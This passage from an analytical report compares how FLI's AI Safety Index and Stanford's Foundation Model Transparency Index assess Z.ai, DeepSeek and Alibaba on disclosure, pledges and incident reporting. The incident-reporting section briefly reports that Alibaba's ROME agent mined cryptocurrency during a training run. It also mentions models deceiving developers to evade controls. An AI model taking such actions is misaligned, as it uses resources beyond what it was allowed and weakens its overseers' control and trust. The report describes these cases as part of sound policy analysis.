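| Seoul commitments | Signed, but no framework published | Not signed | Not signed | 6 signed |
| FLI survey | Returned | Not returned | Not returned | 4 returned it |
| Superintelligence statement | Chief executive signed | None | None | Some staff at 3, no leaders |
| Incident reporting | Legal duty to tell regulators | Legal duty to tell regulators | Legal duty to tell regulators | 3 have published reports on misuse |
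| Talk of extreme risks | Some, from leaders | A little, from staff | Rare | Leaders at 5, to varying degrees |
| Policy engagement | Nothing listed | Helped draft a voluntary standard | Helped draft a binding standard | Ranges from support for safety laws to lobbying against them |

### System prompts and behaviour specifications

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. FLI wants companies to publish the exact text, keep a history of changes and explain the main choices. A behaviour specification is a longer document describing how the developer wants its models to act, including when two instructions conflict. OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long. Anthropic's ranks four priorities, with safety first and helpfulness last.

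None of the Chinese companies publishes either document, nor do Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, which make up half of the Western companies. Anthropic is the only one of the nine that publishes both, though its published system prompts omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI started publishing its prompts after two unauthorised changes to them in 2025, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements.

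A developer in Beijing can publish its existing system prompt as easily as one in San Francisco, so location doesn't explain this gap. The Chinese companies may be reluctant to publish their prompts if they contain instructions on politically sensitive subjects. That reason is speculative, and it wouldn't explain why Google DeepMind keeps its prompts private.

For Z.ai and DeepSeek, a behaviour specification would probably be more useful. People who download a model can write their own system prompt, so they need to know what the developer trained the model to do. For example, the US government's testers found that GLM-5.2 never refused to write exploits for Chrome, but without a specification they couldn't tell whether Z.ai had wanted it to refuse.

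Publishing these documents might not raise a company's grade by much, though. Google DeepMind got a B- in this domain without publishing either, while xAI published its prompts and got a D.

### Which pledges could the Chinese companies join?

Three of the five cooperation indicators concern schemes that governments set up outside China. The other two are FLI's own survey and its statement on superintelligence.

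The G7 scheme fits Chinese companies worst. It is a questionnaire about how a developer manages risk, based on an 11-action code of conduct, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. G7 officials oversaw the drafting, with advice from experts in G7 countries, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* explains. China isn't in the G7, and FLI notes this beside all three companies' missing reports.

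It isn't clear that the scheme excludes Chinese companies. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in the pilot, according to the CADE Project's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, so at least three of the countries were outside the G7. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler version for "a broad range of organisations". But Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university publication, describes eligible organisations as coming from OECD "and related countries", which may leave China out. Reviewers should probably have ignored this indicator for the Chinese companies. Meta, xAI and Mistral are all based in G7 countries, so they have less excuse for not reporting.

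The EU's code, by contrast, helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and companies outside Europe can sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI both did. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised all three Chinese companies to consider signing, so it evidently thought they could. A company with little business in Europe has less reason to sign, and complying takes substantial work. Signatories must write a specification of how the model should behave, including its system prompt, and must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days. If Z.ai signed and complied, it would have to prepare the documents it now lacks.

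The Seoul commitments were open to Chinese companies from the start. The organisers approached several before the summit, but only Z.ai signed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which cautions that the others weren't necessarily uninterested. Companies had another chance in February 2025, when the British government added more signatories. MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese names on the list, including MiniMax, in which Alibaba is an investor. DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore probably have signed too, although signing doesn't guarantee compliance, as Z.ai failed to publish the framework it had promised.

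Z.ai did best on FLI's own two indicators. It returned the survey, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Only 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined had signed, none of them a corporate leader. Zhang's signature is a notable public position for the head of a leading developer, but it doesn't commit Z.ai to anything. Readers who doubt that a ban is wise might also ask why agreeing with FLI's campaign should improve a company's safety grade.

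The bigger problem with this group of indicators is that it includes no Chinese pledge, even though what a company signs depends partly on which governments it needs to please. All three Chinese companies signed an industry pledge in December 2024, which could earn them some credit under Safety Frameworks but earns them none here. If FLI added an indicator for it, the Chinese companies would do well and the Western ones would presumably get no credit.

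Still, the choice of pledges can't explain the Chinese companies' low overall grades. Even if reviewers had raised each company's grade in this domain by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by only about 0.17. That would have moved Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud from a D- to a D and left DeepSeek with an F.

### Incident reporting in China

Chinese developers must report some incidents to the government. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that finds its model has produced unlawful content must remove the content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the problem to the authorities. It must also report users who misuse the service. Separate rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes require companies to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and promptly inform the internet regulator.

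In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the Chinese companies credit for these duties, which the reviewers thought strengthened "baseline transparency". But the duties make the companies more transparent only to the regulator. A report to the Cyberspace Administration of China doesn't inform users or help other developers avoid the same mistake.

New American laws also require developers to report incidents to the authorities first. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. The clearer difference from the Chinese rules is in what developers must report. California's definition includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Chinese rules mainly concern illegal content, so a model could mislead the engineers testing it without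 triggering any duty that FLI lists.

Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency during a training run. The generative AI rules probably didn't require Alibaba to report this, because the agent hadn't given illegal content to a user. California's law may not have required a report either, since nobody was hurt. Alibaba's researchers described the incident in a paper anyway. The indicator should reward this sort of openness, but FLI's entry for Alibaba under incident reporting mentions only the company's legal duties.

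Some Western companies go further by regularly publishing accounts of misuse. The Future of Life Institute lists nine from OpenAI between February 2024 and February 2026, including details such as which groups OpenAI had banned and how they had used its models. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also belong to an industry group whose members have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, although the group hasn't revealed which companies shared what. The institute lists nothing comparable from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

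Z.ai's policy of notifying a regulator about an unacceptably risky model follows the Chinese pattern. Z.ai did not choose the survey's next option, which added a public statement once it was safe to make one.

China's more ambitious but non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* calls for a database of AI vulnerabilities and a way for developers, service providers and technical institutions to warn one another about threats. It also encourages exchanges with other countries. Such sharing would do more for safety than reports that stay with a regulator, but FLI gives no evidence that any of the three companies takes part.

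### What the companies' leaders have said

Z.ai's leaders have been the most open of the three about extreme risks. Besides Zhang's signature, FLI records that he and Tang Jie, the company's founder and chief scientist, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems with human aims. Z.ai doesn't discuss the subject in its official communications.

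At DeepSeek, the warnings have come from employees. Chen Deli, a researcher, told a state-backed technology conference in late 2025 that he was optimistic about AI itself but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to eventually free people from all work, which would "shake society to its core". His warning was serious, but it concerned jobs rather than losing control of AI. DeepSeek's head of AI governance also spoke about ethical guardrails in September 2025.

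Liang Wenfeng, who controls DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. According to a Reuters report that FLI cites, the Chinese government told the company not to talk to the media without approval. If so, we can infer little about his beliefs from his silence, and this indicator is less fair to DeepSeek than to a company whose chief executive can speak freely.

FLI found that Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks, and it quotes no statement from any of them.

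Public warnings about AI risk do not earn a company a high grade by themselves. Elon Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", but xAI still got a D in this domain. Reviewers criticized the gap between his warnings and his company's conduct, and made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". FLI lists no such dismissal from any of the three Chinese companies.

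FLI lists no Chinese company as having lobbied against a safety law, which Meta and OpenAI have done. DeepSeek helped draft the voluntary standard that developers use for their compulsory security assessments, and Alibaba helped draft the binding one on labelling AI-generated content. FLI treats this as constructive, but it doesn't know what the companies argued for, and they may have made the standards stricter or weaker. American lobbying is easier to judge because companies and their trade groups often oppose bills in public.

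The D grades therefore don't quite fit. On FLI's scale, a D describes a company that rarely discloses anything meaningful, cooperates little, and has messaging that "downplays risks or discourages stronger oversight". The description of disclosure fits all three companies fairly well, especially DeepSeek and Alibaba, but FLI presents no evidence for the description of their messaging.

### Why the grades fell

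In Winter 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek each had a C- in this domain, and Alibaba Cloud had a D+. If FLI rounds down, Z.ai has since lost more than 0.6 points, DeepSeek more than 0.7, and Alibaba Cloud more than 0.2. The indicators and the grading scale stayed the same.

Alibaba Cloud's entries on all ten indicators also have the same substance in both editions, so its fall must come from the reviewers or the background information they received. Two of the eight earlier reviewers had left and a new one had joined. FLI had also added the American incident-reporting laws to the background information, which may have made China's rules look narrow. In Winter 2025, reviewers praised both DeepSeek's and Alibaba's work on national standards and the mandatory incident reports. FLI's Summer 2026 discussion of the domain mentions neither.

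Z.ai's evidence did get worse. In Winter 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. FLI couldn't find the document, and half a year later Z.ai said it had not published one. Reviewers who noticed the contradiction may have trusted its other answers less. Z.ai also lost some visible credit for its emergency drills and rollback tests. FLI had previously listed them under incident reporting but left them out of that entry in Summer 2026, although Z.ai had reported them again.

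DeepSeek's larger fall is harder to explain. FLI cited the same speeches in both editions, but first described DeepSeek's staff as "increasingly engaging" with existential risks and later as engaging "a little more". That seems a small reason to lose 0.7 points. DeepSeek also dropped below Alibaba Cloud, even though the two companies have the same record on pledges and DeepSeek's staff have said more about the dangers of AI. Reviewers may have been influenced by evidence from other domains, such as Alibaba's openness about misaligned behaviour in its models.

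Google DeepMind rose from a C to a B-, a gain of at least 0.4 points, although its evidence had hardly changed either, so the reviewers didn't simply become stricter with everyone. Scores in this domain can apparently move by half a point without much new information, which makes the lower grades poor evidence that the Chinese companies became more secretive.

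## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and other scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) leaves its scorers much less room for judgement than FLI's letter grades do. A developer either gets the point for an indicator or doesn't, and the researchers publish their reason. The index is therefore a useful check on whether the Chinese companies disclose as little as FLI's reviewers thought.

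### How a developer earns a point

Each indicator has a question, notes on what counts as an answer, and an invented example of a good one. To earn the point for training hardware, for instance, a developer must name the type of chip and say how many it used, to at least one significant figure. Two researchers score every answer separately and then settle any disagreements. Wan and colleagues report that in the 2025 edition the two agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions before discussing them. FLI publishes no comparable figure for its panel.

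Developers can contribute their own reports. In April 2025 the researchers invited 23 companies to answer all 100 questions about their flagship models, and seven agreed. A company's answers can include information it has never published, because the report becomes public. The researchers wrote the reports for six other companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, from public documents. They had an AI agent search for material they might have missed, and a Chinese-speaking member of the team did an extra search on the two Chinese companies. They had also invited Z.ai, which didn't reply, and Baidu, which declined.

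All 13 companies then saw their draft scores and could object or add information. Scores rose by almost ten points on average at this stage. DeepSeek responded to its draft, but Alibaba doesn't appear to have.

A developer can even earn some points by admitting that it does nothing. DeepSeek missed nine points of this kind, according to the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The nine indicators cover:

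- free model access for outside researchers
- testing by outsiders before release
- contracts with risk evaluators
- protection of the weights against theft
- risk thresholds
- bug bounties
- a process for reporting flaws
- legal protection for good-faith researchers
- evaluations with government bodies

If DeepSeek really had none of these, it could have raised its score from 32 to 41, the average that year, by saying so in nine sentences, without making its models any safer.

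The admissions would still have been useful, because customers are better off knowing that nobody outside the company has tested a model than having to guess. But FLI's reviewers would probably have marked DeepSeek down for the same nine sentences.

### The 2025 scores

IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs scored 66. Then came Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18). Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI shared last place with 14. DeepSeek was eighth of 13 and Alibaba tenth. A few passages in the paper give slightly different totals for Anthropic and Meta, but these match the published average of 40.69.

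The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on knowing how a supplier built its model before relying on it. FLI doesn't grade any of the three. IBM, the most transparent developer in the index, estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, which suggests that IBM is not the developer most likely to build something dangerous. The researchers disclose that Stanford has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scores.

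The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the six, which the researchers all scored in the same way. Both were slightly more open than that group's average, and only Anthropic scored higher within it.

Companies that wrote reports scored higher partly because they could answer questions that no public document covered, but they also seem to be more open in general. Wan and colleagues compared companies on six indicators for which any disclosure would already have been public, such as open weights and a change log. Those that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably have scored a good deal higher by taking part, but not high enough to match IBM unless they were also willing to reveal more.

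Alibaba's score of 26 may also be a little too low. The AI agent and the human researchers each found relevant material on 16 indicators that the other had missed. The researchers combined the two searches, but since each search missed so much, both may have overlooked something.

The table shows the percentage of available points each company earned in the 15 largest areas. OpenAI is a useful comparison because its total was only three points above DeepSeek's.

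| Area (points available) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | OpenAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data (12) | 17% | 17% | 8% | 31% |
| Size and content of the data (5) | 20% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power (9) | 44% | 11% | 0% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model (4) | 75% | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| Access to the model (4) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Capabilities (4) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
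| Risks (5) | 20% | 0% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards trained into the model (5) | 20% | 0% | 80% | 37% |
| Release (8) | 63% | 63% | 63% | 69% |
| Usage data (5) | 0% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Impact (7) | 0% | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour (4) | 75% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Rules for users (5) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Safeguards in products and for customers (5) | 0% | 40% | 100% | 75% |

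DeepSeek and OpenAI reached similar totals but had only ten points in common. DeepSeek earned most of its other points by explaining how it built its model, while OpenAI earned many of its own by explaining how it deals with risks and misuse.

DeepSeek and Alibaba got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Alibaba earned only three points that DeepSeek missed. One was for explaining how it labels and retires model versions, and the other two were for helping outside developers and business customers defend against attacks.

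### What DeepSeek publishes and what it leaves out

In the index's three main parts, DeepSeek earned 11 of 34 points for what goes into a model, 14 of 30 for the model and its release, and 7 of 36 for what happens afterwards. It was above average in the first part and about average in the second. In the third, where the average was almost 18, no company scored lower. Of Alibaba's 26 points, 12 came from the second part and about 7 from each of the others.

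The researchers scored DeepSeek on R1, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek also earned points for publishing R1's architecture, naming the model it was built on, and describing each stage of training and its purpose. Its papers report that it trained the underlying V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Training took about 67 days, including the extra training that turned V3 into R1. OpenAI and Google earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models.

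DeepSeek disclosed much less about where its data came from. It wrote that V3's training data consisted of web pages and e-books, but it didn't list its main sources or explain how it got the e-books. It also didn't name the program it uses to collect web pages, which website owners need to know to block it. Somebody asked for the name on GitHub and got no answer. DeepSeek didn't say what it pays the people who write or label training data, or where they work.

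Some of these decisions were strict. DeepSeek estimated the computing cost at $5.6 million for V3 and $294,000 for the additional training for R1, but it got no point for cost because it left out staff, data and all other expenses. It also got no point for the amount of computation, although readers can estimate that from the chip hours it published.

Other scoring decisions were generous. DeepSeek earned a point for its product roadmap by telling readers to look forward to "multimodal support and other cutting-edge features". It earned another for disclosing its safeguards, with a general description of training R1 to be helpful and harmless. Every point counts equally, so the roadmap line added as much to DeepSeek's score as a full set of risk tests would have.

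DeepSeek earned no points on use. It didn't disclose how many people use its own products, how its users divide between consumers and businesses, or which governments are customers. It could have reported on its chatbot and paid service, even though a developer can't easily track downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

DeepSeek also got none of the seven points for monitoring after release. Its terms of use forbid people to look for vulnerabilities without permission, which could deter well-meaning researchers. The company had no security contact when Wiz found its exposed database, but Stanford CRFM later found a "report a vulnerability" button on its website. DeepSeek got no point for the button because the company didn't explain what happens after a report.

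DeepSeek also disclosed little about risk. It earned a point for listing the risks it considered, including false statements, privacy, copyright, data security and bias. The list doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, but the point didn't require either. DeepSeek reported no test results for any of the risks when it released R1.

That last omission was common. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for most of the risks they had named and published the results at release. Google, Meta and Amazon also did not earn this point. By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while results on its risks can be used in lawsuits against the developer.

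### Does the FMTI support FLI's grades?

The three areas of the FMTI closest to FLI's concerns are risks, safeguards trained into the model, and monitoring after release. Together they are worth 17 points. Eight companies appear in both indices.

| Company | FMTI total (of 100) | Points in the three safety areas (of 17) | Place in FLI's Summer 2026 edition (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 | 1st |
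| OpenAI | 35 | 12 | 2nd |
| Google | 41 | 6 | 3rd |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | 4th |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 6th |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 7th |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 8th |
| Mistral | 18 | 4 | 9th |

The same three companies lead on these 17 points as in the FLI index, by a wide margin over everyone except Mistral. The lower halves of the two rankings match less closely. Mistral earned more of the safety points than either Chinese company but came last in the FLI index. We can't conclude much from the order of the bottom five, because they earned so few points between them and FLI graded newer models.

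A separate team using a yes-or-no checklist also found that DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose very little about risk, which is fairly good evidence that FLI's reviewers were not simply prejudiced against Chinese companies. The FMTI isn't one of FLI's 37 indicators, so a low FMTI score doesn't directly lower an FLI grade. Stanford researchers did build HELM Safety, which FLI uses to judge how models behave, but the FMTI doesn't count those results.

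The two indices aren't fully independent, though. Both teams rely heavily on public documents, so both would miss careful work that a company keeps private. They may also share assumptions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they all work in the United States and that some of their indicators may reflect a Western idea of accountability. A Chinese developer might answer to its government in ways that no FMTI indicator covers. Agreement between the indices therefore confirms that the companies published little, but they may have done more than they published.

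They also differ on some details. FLI gave both Chinese companies a "Yes" for watermarking because Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content. Neither company earned the FMTI's point for disclosing how people can detect its model's output. The labelling standard was new in 2025, which may explain part of the difference. But a company doesn't earn an FMTI point for having a legal duty unless it also explains what it does.

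System prompts are another example. FLI found none published by DeepSeek in 2026, but DeepSeek must have earned the FMTI's point for its system prompt, given its score for rules on model behaviour. The FMTI requires only the default prompt on one channel, whereas FLI also looks for a history of changes and an explanation. DeepSeek may also have published less about V4 than about R1.

The scores are now rather old. Stanford CRFM still lists the December 2025 edition, which covers R1 and Qwen 3, as the latest. DeepSeek's December 2026 safety policy could earn the company the point for risk thresholds if it explains what would block or delay a release. The EU's AI Act may also improve disclosure about data. It requires developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties for breaking the rules began in August 2026. The researchers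 expected this to raise scores in later editions.

Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, although the 2025 indicators were stricter. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. DeepSeek, which published long papers on both V3 and R1, scored one point higher than Meta.

### SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Seoul commitments

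SaferAI's risk management ratings can't add much to the evidence on the Chinese companies. A ranking of published frameworks, like the one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, can give a low score to a company with a weak framework while leaving out a company that published none. FLI grades both, but it borrows SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so when the two agree about a company's framework, that is closer to one assessment than to two independent ones.

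Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety. FLI used his list of safety publications, so the two projects are not fully independent in how they assess Western companies' research. FLI's staff added the Chinese entries themselves, and his list therefore doesn't confirm their count of zero relevant papers from Z.ai and DeepSeek.

Trackers of the Seoul commitments, such as METR's count of published policies, show that Z.ai broke its promise but have nothing to check for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which made none. A reader who saw only such a tracker might conclude that Z.ai was the least responsible of the three, when it was the only one willing to make the commitment. A tracker does provide a separate check on whether a document exists, but FLI's reviewers had already counted the missing framework against Z.ai, so it shouldn't count against the company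 again.

One scorecard from outside AI safety suggests that a Chinese company can improve on a Western index. Ranking Digital Rights' *Digital platforms* assesses how large internet companies treat users' privacy and freedom of expression. Alibaba improved its overall score more than any of the other 13 platforms, although it was still more open about privacy than about freedom of expression. South Korea had also fined its shopping site AliExpress for mishandling users' information, so better disclosure didn't always mean better conduct. The assessment covers Alibaba's online platforms rather than Qwen, but the improvement makes it harder to argue that such a company can't meet Western expectations about disclosure.
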